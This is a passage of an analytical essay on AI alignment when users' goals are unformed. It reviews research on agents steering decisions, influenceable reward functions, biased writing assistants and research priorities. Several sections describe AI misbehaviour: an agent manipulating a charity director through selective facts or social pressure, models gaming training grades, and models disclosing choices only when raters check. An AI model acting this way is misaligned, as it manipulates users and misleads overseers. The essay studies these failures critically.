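The director did what an overseer should do by noticing the missing appeals process. Teachers also revise their marking schemes after reading some of the essays, then re-mark the ones they have already graded. Changing standards are mainly a problem for methods that collect judgements once and treat them as final, and fixing this takes fairly little work if someone keeps the old outputs and grades them again.

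It is harder to tell an improved standard from a lowered one. The person who went from "all proper nouns" to "most" would give the same marks whether they had realised that the first rule was too strict or had got used to the model's mistakes.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people adapted them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. Their study can't confirm this doubt, since it covered nine experts for less than an hour on one simple task, and none of them was producing training data.

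Later research has tried to account for changing standards instead of assuming they stay fixed. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that helps people derive criteria by comparing outputs that deserve the same score with outputs that deserve different ones. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) distinguishes improvement in a system from greater leniency in its judges. The researchers tuned an AI system for generating research ideas to one wave of human ratings, then collected a second wave and used a set of control ideas to measure how far the standard had shifted. If ratings of the new ideas and the unchanged control ideas both rise by half a point, the system hasn't improved.

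### Twenty choices on one long task

An agent that runs the whole grants programme has to decide much more than who gets a grant. It might choose deadlines, the size of each grant, the wording of the form and what counts as proof of income. Suppose it makes 20 such choices, and each has a 95% chance of the director's later approval. If the approvals are independent, the chance that the director approves all 20 is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%.

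On average, though, the director would object to only one choice in 20, and it might be a minor one, such as the font. The approvals probably aren't independent either, because an agent that understands the director well will tend to get most of the choices right together. If approvals always went together, the chance of full approval would be 95%.

Checkpoints also change the result. The table assumes that the director reviews the agent's choices and corrects every unwanted one they notice.

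| Share of unwanted choices the director notices | Chance that none is left |
|---|---:|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 60% |
| Four in five | 82% |
| All | 100% |

When later choices build on earlier ones, more frequent reviews reduce rework. If the agent has to redo everything from the first unwanted choice onwards, a single review at the end means redoing about eight of the 20 choices on average. Reviewing after every five choices reduces that to about three in total, ignoring any new mistakes in the repairs.

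Another approach is to make choices easy to reverse. If the director can easily undo 15 of the 20, only five have to be right the first time, and the chance of that is 77%. If only two are hard to undo, the chance is 90%. The director still has to notice which of the other choices to undo.

In practice, some choices are also more open than others. The director's request gives no reason to prefer one group of recipients, so the agent's guess might have a 50% chance of approval. If the other 19 choices each have a 95% chance, the chance that the director approves all 20 falls to 19%. Asking the director to choose the recipients first doubles that to 38%, a much larger gain than asking about the font would give.

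The calculation has a deeper weakness when intent is unformed, because it uses approval as a sign that the agent chose what the director wanted. If a plan is polished enough, every choice in it might have a 99% chance of approval just because the director never noticed most of them.

Measured success rates on open-ended tasks are often well below 95%. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with requirements the user had left unstated, such as protecting someone's privacy. The best model passed 48.3%. The unstated requirements were mostly things a sensible user would have wanted all along, so the test concerns unspoken rather than unformed intent.

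Agents don't reliably ask more questions when instructions are vaguer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on instructions with four levels of vagueness about what the user intended. As the instructions got vaguer, Claude Code, running one of Anthropic's small Haiku models, asked the user a question in 30%, 34%, 63% and then 50% of runs. The software around the model also mattered. One OpenAI model asked about three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex tool as in another tool, and the researchers suspect this is because Codex gives it an explicit way to ask.

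### What happened when 802 developers used more AI

If more delegation led to more unwanted choices, a company that handed most of its programming to AI should have had to undo more work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of a business-software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

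Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, about 90% were labelled as written by AI. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

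It is also decent evidence against a simple version of the compounding argument, in which more AI work soon means more rejected work. But the median pull request in April 2026 changed only 61 lines, and someone could turn down each one separately. The company was delegating many short tasks, which is quite different from leaving an agent alone with 20 connected choices.

A reversal also requires someone to notice a problem, object to it, and decide to undo the change rather than patch it. At this company, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. He et al. warn that many defects and maintenance problems don't lead to reversals, and that the company may have applied its AI label more often to safer changes.

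Evidence on human review from other settings is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes. The median gap was about eight percentage points. It disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

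Reversals are even weaker evidence of ill-formed intent. Programmers undo code that breaks something, but they rarely undo a working feature that nobody would have asked for after a little thought. Once other code depends on the feature, removing it takes more work, so people may keep a choice they dislike. Judged by reversals, the under-25 rule would count as a success as long as nobody at the charity questioned it.

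A better test would be to sample changes that a company has kept, list the choices that AI made in each, and ask the people responsible a month later which choices they would have made differently and which they hadn't known about.

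## When helping someone form a goal becomes steering them

Even if the agent asked the charity's director about every choice, the answers might not be entirely the director's own. The agent would pick the questions, the facts that came with them and the order of the options, and all of these could affect what the director decided. This causes trouble for both sides of the dispute:

1. People who haven't settled what they want are easy to influence.
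2. An assistant can't help someone decide without choosing what to show them and what to leave out.
3. So an assistant that helps people form goals will also shape those goals, whether or not anybody means it to.
4. People often can't tell how much it shaped them, and may be happy with the result either way.
5. So they depend on what the assistant is trying to do, which is a question for alignment research.

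The first step has some support from psychology. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were initially weak or uncertain.

If the argument is right, a product team could invent goal-formation support for good commercial reasons and still need an aligned model to run it. But the argument also raises a problem for people who want alignment research to provide this support, because training a model to help people form goals could make it better at influencing them before anyone can reliably tell good influence from bad. Much more than grants may be at stake, since *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* predicts that people will consult assistants about long-term plans and life goals.

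### Four ways to influence the director

An agent can give the director relevant facts, such as how many local pensioners live alone and how many people under 25 are out of work.

It can structure the decision, for instance by asking what the charity hopes to have achieved in three years and then comparing both programmes with the answer.

It can nudge the director by making one choice easier without hiding the other, perhaps by writing a full plan for young people and two lines about older people.

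The assistant can also manipulate the director by misleading them or exploiting a weakness. It might hint that the trustees look down on directors who hesitate, or leave out the loneliness figures to keep them from changing the director's mind.

The boundaries aren't sharp. An agent can manipulate someone using only true facts if it selects them carefully enough, and it always has to list some option first. A useful check is whether the agent could tell the director exactly what it was doing without spoiling the effect. "I've put the local figures in a table" passes easily, but "I left out the loneliness figures so that you'd agree with me" does not. Nudges are harder to judge this way. An agent could openly say that it wrote more about young people because it found more information about them, and the director might still be swayed by the longer plan.

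### Why the director's approval can't settle the matter

We can't just ask the director afterwards. Suppose the agent first discusses both groups with the director, then plans whichever programme the director prefers. The table shows how the director would rate each programme out of 10 after each of three possible discussions.

| How the agent discusses the groups | Programme for young people | Programme for older people | Rating of the one it plans |
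|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evenly | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Talks up young people | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Talks up older people | 3 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that aims for the highest rating will talk up one of the groups, and it doesn't matter which. Either way, the director will be delighted and glad to have avoided the programme they now rate at 3.

To choose between the ratings, we need a view about which changes of mind should count, and we can't get that from the ratings themselves. We could judge both outcomes by the ratings from the even discussion, which favour older people by one point, but a rule that always used earlier ratings would also make the agent ignore what the director learned at the lunch club.

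### Eight objectives for people who change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem formally. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts, the world changes and the agent collects a reward. It then lets the person's reward function change too, partly in response to what the AI does. The assistance games described earlier mostly keep the reward function fixed.

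In one example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. Once they have converted him, he rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, converting him scores −100 after one round, 0 after two and +100 after three. So a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them scores higher by converting him if it plans at least three rounds ahead. If only Bob's final opinion counts, planning one round ahead is enough.

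Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the AI can cause one permanent change in what a person wants. Suppose the AI could get a higher average reward after the change than the best average it could get without it. Then the best strategy for any AI that plans far enough ahead and adds up rewards as they come is to influence the person.

They compare eight objectives that an AI could have and find a fault in each:

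| Objective | Preferences that count | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | The AI may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those preferences, and may still influence them badly |
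| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still use quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
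| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

Carroll and colleagues show that an AI optimizing initial reward, which means serving only your original wishes, can still have a reason to change them, even though this seems like the safe choice. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he rated every day at −10.

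ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows an AI to influence people only if the result is at least as good as having no AI under every set of preferences they could come to have. An agent that corrected the director's arithmetic would surely pass. An agent that planned a programme for either group would fail if a director who favoured the other group would have preferred no plan.

The researchers assume the AI already knows all possible reward functions and how they change, which no real system does. That strengthens their case, since the difficulty remains even with perfect information. They also point out that the mathematics can't always show which influence is acceptable. The numbers for Bob could equally describe someone who hates exercise until a coach gets them started, and most people would be happy for the coach to carry on.

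Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends through changes of mind without a theory of how to do it. They also link current training to the faulty objectives. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks resemble real-time reward, and chatbots are usually trained on people's ratings of finished answers, which resembles final reward.

### Can an AI that follows intent wear down agency?

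Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, draw a much stronger conclusion. By agency, they mean people's power to control their present and future goals, including social and political ones. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's intentions come partly from their surroundings, so an AI can change them.
2. An AI that tries to satisfy intentions will find it easier to do so if it changes or narrows them.
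3. Nothing in human evolution protects people from this, and they can feel in control when they aren't.
4. So AI systems aligned with human intent will tend to reduce human agency, even if they never lie or seek power.
5. So developers should make preserving agency a separate goal and penalise its loss.

The claims about human psychology are plausible, and the experiments below support them. The claim that satisfying intentions gives an AI a reason to change them is weaker. It holds for an AI that maximises satisfaction, like the agent that talked up one group to get a 9, but an AI can be aligned in Christiano's sense without maximising satisfaction. If the director wants to make up their own mind, an AI that steers them isn't doing what they want, so it isn't aligned.

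This defence works only if the director has a view about how they want to be helped. Most people probably object to being manipulated, but few have thought about which plan an agent should show them first. Mitelut and colleagues are right that following intent offers little protection where people have no such view.

They also report simulations in which AI systems drastically changed people's values even though other influences were ten to a hundred times stronger. Whether this would happen outside a simulation depends on what those other influences do. Suppose each conversation moves a person 1% of the remaining way towards the AI's view. After 200 conversations, they will have moved 87% of the way if the other influences in their life push in random directions and cancel out. But if friends and experience also pull them 10% of the way back to their original view each time, they will never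 get more than about 9% of the way.

Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems will increasingly have to judge what preserves human agency, because people won't be able to predict the long-term effects themselves. Under this remedy, the director would, oddly, rely on an AI to decide how much to rely on AI. They also suggest hard limits on an AI's influence over people's values. These would avoid some of the problem, but somebody would still have to measure the influence.

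### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran propose limits of this kind. They start from three claims about preferences: that they come in layers, from passing urges to lasting values; that they change; and that people construct them partly through interaction. Since an AI can't avoid taking part in this, they want alignment to govern how it does so. In their framework, Constructive Alignment, an AI tries to improve a person's wellbeing as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

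- It should not create too much conflict between the person's layers of preference.
- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back at the end.
- It should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

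Most researchers would accept the three claims, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's betting experiments support the third. The constraints are harder to defend individually. If the agent talks the director into the programme for young people, the director will endorse it in retrospect, so retrospective endorsement has the same fault as final reward. The rule about beliefs prohibits lying but may allow an agent to choose its true facts selectively. And an agent could reduce inner conflict by persuading the director to stop worrying about loneliness.

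That makes the limit on influence especially important, but it measures the size of a change rather than how it came about. In the earlier example, the plan for older people won if loneliness had more than 60% of the weight. An agent that slyly moved the director from 58% to 62% would change who got the money with a shift of only four points. Suggesting a visit to the lunch club might move the director by 30 points, and few people would object.

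Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the constraints' limits and which baseline to use. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their most practical suggestion is that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so that a tool for writing toasts would need much less scrutiny than an adviser someone consults every day.

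### Writing with a biased assistant

Several experiments show that AI can change people's opinions while they think they are just getting help. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

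Larger experiments published in March 2026 involved more than 2,500 people and covered topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who saw suggestions from a biased AI, including those who accepted none of them, moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a 1-to-5 scale. About three quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

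The effect also appears in online search. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that people who read an AI summary above or among their search results gave opinions closer to the summary's stance than people who saw no summary. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement didn't affect what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

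*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied how this happens by showing 19 people replays of their own writing sessions and analysing logs from 1,291 sessions. The assistant offered a suggestion whenever the writer paused, typically for about two seconds, so the suggestion often arrived before the writer had finished thinking. People then considered whether they agreed with it instead of working out what they thought themselves. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong". People who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it in their writing, so it still set their topic.

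The assistant supplied about 31% of the text but saved writers only about 7.5% of their time, presumably because reading suggestions takes time. Topics it suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished essays. Part of this correlation may reflect the writers' influence on the assistant, since it based its suggestions on what they had already written.

The writing experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased, and opinions recorded soon after writing an essay may not last. Half a point is also only an eighth of the scale's range. But the charity's agent favoured young people without being told to, and the director's view was less settled than many people's views on the death penalty.

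### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms. Claude models rated each conversation from none to severe, and in a check against human ratings, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level.

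Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development.

About 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 270, showed signs that somebody had actually acted against their own values. Often they had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, the category closest to the director's problem. They would have found one only if the user had recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation, so this is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen. They would probably have missed the grants plan too, because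 it was a single work request from a satisfied customer.

Users' approval is weak evidence that a conversation was good for them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had already noticed and regretted it.

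Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so training on the reward model's scores alone probably wouldn't remove the problem or make it much worse.

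Moderate and severe cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Refusing to help also has effects

One reply is that an assistant can't stay neutral by declining to help. If the agent returns a finished plan without discussing the recipients, the plan may anchor the director. If it refuses to discuss recipients at all, the director may fall back on habit or on whichever trustee speaks first. Objectives that compare an AI's actions with doing nothing have a similar problem, because it isn't clear what "nothing" means once someone has asked for help.

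The reply shows that some influence is unavoidable, but not that all influence is equal. An agent that describes both groups fairly gives the director a better chance to think than one that describes only young people.

A model can also influence many more charities than a trustee can. Trustees in different towns will push their charities in different directions, but if 1,000 charities consult the same model and it tips one in ten towards young people, 100 programmes will move the same way. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, made a similar point about elections when he told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to decide one.

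### Keeping options open

An assistant may be able to help without guessing the person's goal. Researchers use "empowerment" for a measure of how much control someone has over what happens next. It is often defined as the mutual information between a person's actions and the outcomes, which is how much the outcome depends on what they do. If each action reliably leads to a different outcome, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. A director who can choose any of four programmes has log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the assistant accepts a donation that only two of the programmes could use, the director has 1 bit left.

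An agent that tried to preserve empowerment would look for money without conditions attached, leave the eligibility rules until last and arrange visits to both groups. It could do this without knowing which group the director would eventually choose.

Empowerment works badly as a goal in itself, though. Choosing one programme means giving up the others, so an agent that aimed only to keep options open would encourage the director never to decide, while pensioners and young people waited. The measure also depends on how we count options. A choice of eight fonts for the application form would add 3 bits, while a choice between two groups of recipients would add only 1. Kanwal and Tran point out that options can stay open after a person stops being willing to consider them. Empowerment is more useful as a temporary safeguard while the AI is unsure what someone wants, which is roughly how Kanwal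 and Tran use it.

### Showing people the influence

Another reply is that people can resist influence if they know about it, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In the 2026 writing experiments, some participants were warned about the AI's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped."

Being able to undo an AI's work may not help much either. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed noticed drifting from a neutral position but was comfortable with it: "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people in the UK gave their views on political questions, and an AI wrote a paragraph for each view. The researchers asked people to edit the paragraphs until they reflected their opinions, but people edited only 23% of them and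 mostly made small changes. Some paragraphs may have needed no editing. But in some cases, the AI had seen only a 0-to-100 rating of how much the person agreed, so it had to make up the reasons. People still edited fewer than 30% of those paragraphs.

More specific warnings might still work, since these experiments didn't test them. "This AI may be biased" gives people nothing specific to correct. If the AI instead said, "I chose young people, and here is the case for older people," the director would know exactly what to reconsider.

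The order in which the person and the AI contribute may matter more. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his. Similarly, an agent could ask the director for a few lines about the programme's purpose before showing any plans. But Kim and colleagues found that questions can fail when people need something to react to. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to ask for the director's own notes, however vague, and then show two plans that differ in whom they serve.

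### The case for simply doing as asked

This care can become paternalism, or interference with people's choices for their own good. The director is a competent adult who asked for a plan. People are entitled to decide quickly, to delegate decisions and to make mistakes. An assistant that responds by asking what they really value assumes they haven't thought enough, often on the basis of one line of text. Its idea of good thinking also comes from its developer, so a single company could influence how millions of people make up their minds. An assistant that only follows instructions has less room to steer people, and its users can more easily check whether it has done its job.

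The results from Sharma and colleagues fit this view better than one might expect. The researchers accept that people may rate disempowering conversations highly because they have a robust desire to defer, and that deferring isn't harmful in itself. They also note that losing a skill needn't disempower anyone, since people who navigate by GPS are no worse off for being unable to steer by the stars.

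This objection is strong for toasts and holidays, and for any decision somebody has knowingly handed over. If the director says "you choose", the agent should choose. But the original request didn't say who should get the grants, so the agent had to pick a group or leave a gap. It could tell the director which it had done in one sentence, without taking any decision away from them. The objection is also weaker when the choice would leave other people worse off. Paternalism concerns the good of the person whose choice it is, and the agent would be mentioning older people mainly for older people's sake.

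A harder case comes from Carroll and colleagues. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Refusing would override what she wants now, but obeying would violate her earlier instruction. Refusing seems defensible, because Alice foresaw this very request and can still order the burger herself. The charity's director, by contrast, never told the agent on Monday to ignore a later change of mind, so the agent should accept Thursday's instruction and plan for older people.

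## Whether alignment researchers should make this a priority

Someone has to work out how an agent should treat Alice's burger and the director's change of mind, but it isn't obvious that this should be an alignment researcher. Calling a problem "alignment" doesn't determine whether alignment researchers should work on it. An agent that keeps choosing a font its user dislikes may be misaligned in a broad sense, but fixing it wouldn't justify taking a researcher off other work. Alignment researchers might reasonably spend time on protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) from theft, even though that is computer security, because a thief could retrain a well-behaved model to do harm.

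### A simple rule

One way to compare problems is to multiply three things:

value of work = stakes × chance that others leave it unsolved × progress per researcher

Whether alignment researchers should make this a priority depends on how much good a solution would do, how likely others are to leave the problem unsolved, and how much one more researcher would achieve. The second factor matters because a researcher adds little by solving something that a company would have solved a month later.

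The table uses invented numbers and leaves out the last factor for now.

| Problem | Stakes | Chance that firms solve it | What is left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ill-formed intent, if firms mostly fix it | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Ill-formed intent, if firms often miss it | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| A rival problem | 20 | 80% | 4 |

Suppose a researcher would make equal progress on either problem. If firms have a 90% chance of solving ill-formed intent, working on the rival problem is worth four times as much. The two are equal at 60%, and at 50% ill-formed intent is worth slightly more. So two people who agree on how much harm ill-formed intent does can still disagree about whether to work on it, if they disagree about how likely firms are to solve it.

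The number of people already working on each problem can change the answer again. If 50 people work on the rival problem, the next one may achieve only half as much there as on a neglected problem, which would reduce the rival's value from 4 to 2. Ill-formed intent would still be worth 2.5 even if firms have a 75% chance of solving it, so the next researcher should choose it. This is a reason to move a few researchers, but it gets weaker with each one who moves.

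A single figure for ill-formed intent also combines mistakes that firms are likely to fix with mistakes that they aren't. Suppose that 6 of its 10 points come from mistakes that customers notice, which firms have a 95% chance of fixing, and 4 from mistakes that customers don't notice, which firms have a 25% chance of fixing. On average, the noticed mistakes would leave 0.3 points and the unnoticed ones 3. Someone who worked on the whole subject could easily spend most of their time on the noticed mistakes.

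### What firms will fix by themselves

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, apply similar reasoning to governments and foundations that fund alignment research. Much of this research makes AI more useful as well as safer, and companies already have strong reasons to make AI more useful. Public money spent on usefulness might just replace work companies would have done. Guest and colleagues therefore want public-interest funders to favour work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness. They don't rule out other work, because a funder with a large budget may run out of the best opportunities and reasonably move on to others.

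Companies would probably work on better clarifying questions even if alignment researchers didn't. People who used CollabLLM were more satisfied and finished sooner, and some coding agents already have a planning mode. Microsoft researchers propose planning aids and support for reflective questions, but they warn that "too much friction will frustrate users, while too little will be ignored".

Firms have much less reason to fix false satisfaction, because customers like the charity's director don't complain about it.

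Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI, thinks that markets leave companies a good deal of freedom in how their AIs respond to ill-formed intent. Its *AI character is a big deal* observes that people often hand over a task without fully specified goals and would be happy with many different responses. For example, someone who asks an AI whom to vote for may have only weak views about the candidates and how to think the question through. If the AI encouraged them to reflect on their values, they might be mildly annoyed, but probably not enough to switch to another AI.

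So a company could afford to make its model mention the choices it has made for the user. The company might not earn anything from this, and Forethought accepts that competition and users' instructions narrow a company's options considerably. But if the change is cheap and customers would tolerate it, persuading a few companies may matter more than years of research.

Outsiders can sometimes speed up work that firms would eventually do anyway. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that outsiders might bring an obviously profitable application forward by only weeks or months, but a neglected one by many months or years. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that firms may respond to outside work by doing less themselves. It recommends choosing applications that firms have little commercial incentive to build, or demonstrating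 that an application is valuable so that firms take it up.

### Aiming an AI before choosing its target

Nate Soares, whose book with Yudkowsky Carlsmith was responding to, has a view of alignment that would put ill-formed intent well down the list. For Soares, most of the problem is getting a powerful AI to aim at anything in particular, and choosing what it should aim at is a smaller part. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

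1. The first very capable AI systems will probably be a messy collection of parts, with no single goal that the rest of the system serves.
2. The way such a system ends up behaving will depend on how it resolves the tensions between those parts, which its builders can't predict.
3. By the time it has settled on one goal, it will be too capable to let anyone change that goal.
4. So builders first need to learn how to give an AI a stable goal of their choosing.

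Soares illustrates this with the task of building an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible. Diamonds are easy to describe, so the exercise isolates the difficulty of making an AI pursue a given target. People often propose training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some situations. Soares thinks this misses the point, because the AI might still pursue something else.

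If nobody can make an AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, it hardly matters how carefully the charity's director chose one. That is a good reason to work on reliability first when the AI is far more capable than people. The reason is weaker for the agents people use now, which usually do plan a grants programme when asked to.

Developers also can't completely separate aiming a model from choosing its target, because the same ratings train it both to follow requests and to handle requests that leave something open.

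Some work on requests from users who haven't settled what they want would also help researchers get models to do what developers intend. Suppose a developer trains a model to tell users whenever it makes an important choice for them, but the model learns to do so only when a rater is likely to check. The developer knew what behavior it wanted but didn't get it. Finding out why would teach researchers something about such failures in a case where mistakes do fairly little harm.

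### Other urgent problems

Alignment researchers have plenty of other work. In November 2026, Christiano warned that models are learning to exploit the grading used in their training. The following month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that leading models are becoming harder to oversee. Work on either problem requires people who can retrain large models and investigate their behavior. Finding out why an agent hides a gap in a request would require the same skills.

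Problems with grading and oversight also affect whether people can trust a model to help them form goals. A model that games its grading could learn to steer the director's decision while appearing to help with it. Progress on grading and oversight would therefore make this kind of help safer, whereas better clarifying questions would do little for grading or oversight.

Christiano has applied similar reasoning to his own time. In an online exchange with Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, Christiano agreed that some situations lead people to think badly, and he supported research on how to help. But he thought he should stay with one approach to intent alignment because he had built up a lot of knowledge about it that would be hard to pass on. He described their disagreement as a mild one about how important each problem was and how much an extra person could achieve.

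### When people's values are unreliable

Machine-learning systems can fail when conditions differ from those in their training, and a small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make them misidentify it. Wei Dai sees no reason to expect people's values to be free of similar faults, since people developed them in a narrow range of situations.

One of Wei Dai's examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have accidentally evolved. The player's intent is likely to be unformed here, and much more is at stake than in a grants programme. Few people have settled views on whether it is acceptable to save the game and switch it off, or on whether it matters if the player never plans to restart it or if an identical copy is running on another computer. Refusing to switch anything off isn't clearly safe either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

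An AI could damage people's values while trying to help them. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or find arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Other AI systems might manipulate people deliberately. Wei Dai expects defending people against manipulation to be harder than manipulating them, because it is easy to check whether somebody has adopted a view but hard to tell manipulation from useful information.

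Another researcher replied that people can reason explicitly as well as follow their instincts, and that this reasoning has worked in a world very different from the one it evolved in. Wei Dai agreed that reasoning and instinct can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction.

These arguments imply much higher stakes than the charity's case does. But they mostly concern AI far more persuasive than today's, so they support research on limiting an AI's influence more than research on whether it asks enough questions about a grants plan.

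### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, gives a separate argument about which problems to choose:

1. Company leaders and policymakers can see and understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to release an AI system until it seems solved.
2. An illegible problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so they may release the system anyway.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.
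4. So work on illegible problems is worth more, and making one legible is almost as good as solving it.

The priority rule therefore also has to subtract any harm the work causes. If work on the rival problem brought a release forward and this caused 2 points of harm, the work's value would fall from 4 to 2.

One reader doubted that leaders would wait for a solution, even to an obvious problem. The reader noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". The reader also asked for examples and suspected that researchers had neglected many illegible problems for good reason. Wei Dai mentions Christiano's counterargument that people may have to solve some legible problems before they can make progress on less legible ones.

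Wei Dai answered the request for examples with a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). Many of the problems are philosophical, and Wei Dai considers one of them, AI systems' competence at philosophy, still largely illegible and neglected. Such a list helps others judge whether the neglect is a mistake, but it can't show that the neglect is one.

Another reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* worried that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main example. Premature execution could be a case of this, if the training that made assistants visibly more helpful also taught them to fill gaps in a request without saying so.

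When a chatbot asks too many questions, users complain, so the problem is legible to the company. The problem with a grants plan that pleases the director is illegible, because the plan improves the company's satisfaction scores. By Wei Dai's reasoning, this makes follow-up studies of the choices that users hadn't noticed especially useful. Clear results could persuade firms to do much of the remaining work, even if they wouldn't delay a release for it, as long as they care whether customers regret what they chose.

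### Tools that help people reflect

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes several tools that could help people make decisions they would still endorse later. Three of them would suit the charity's director:

- **Deep briefing** would set out the options, who cares about each one and what nobody yet knows, with more detail on request.
- **Reflection scaffolding** would act like a patient coach, asking questions and helping the director separate what they want from what they think they should want.
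- **A guardian angel** would run in the background and step in before a likely mistake, for instance when the director was about to publish the under-25 rule.

Forethought thinks people could build a moderately useful coach without much difficulty, since many already use chatbots as coaches. The guardian angel is harder, because people would switch it off if it often interrupted them for no good reason. Those who would benefit most from reflection may also be the least likely to try it. Special tools might be no better than ordinary chatbots, in which case Forethought would try to influence the companies that make them.

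Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* suggests that perhaps 30% of people who work on existential risk should now focus on speeding up useful AI applications. Help with moral reflection is only one of many such applications, which also include forecasting, negotiation, pandemic monitoring and automated safety research. The figure therefore doesn't support moving 30% of alignment researchers to work on goal formation.

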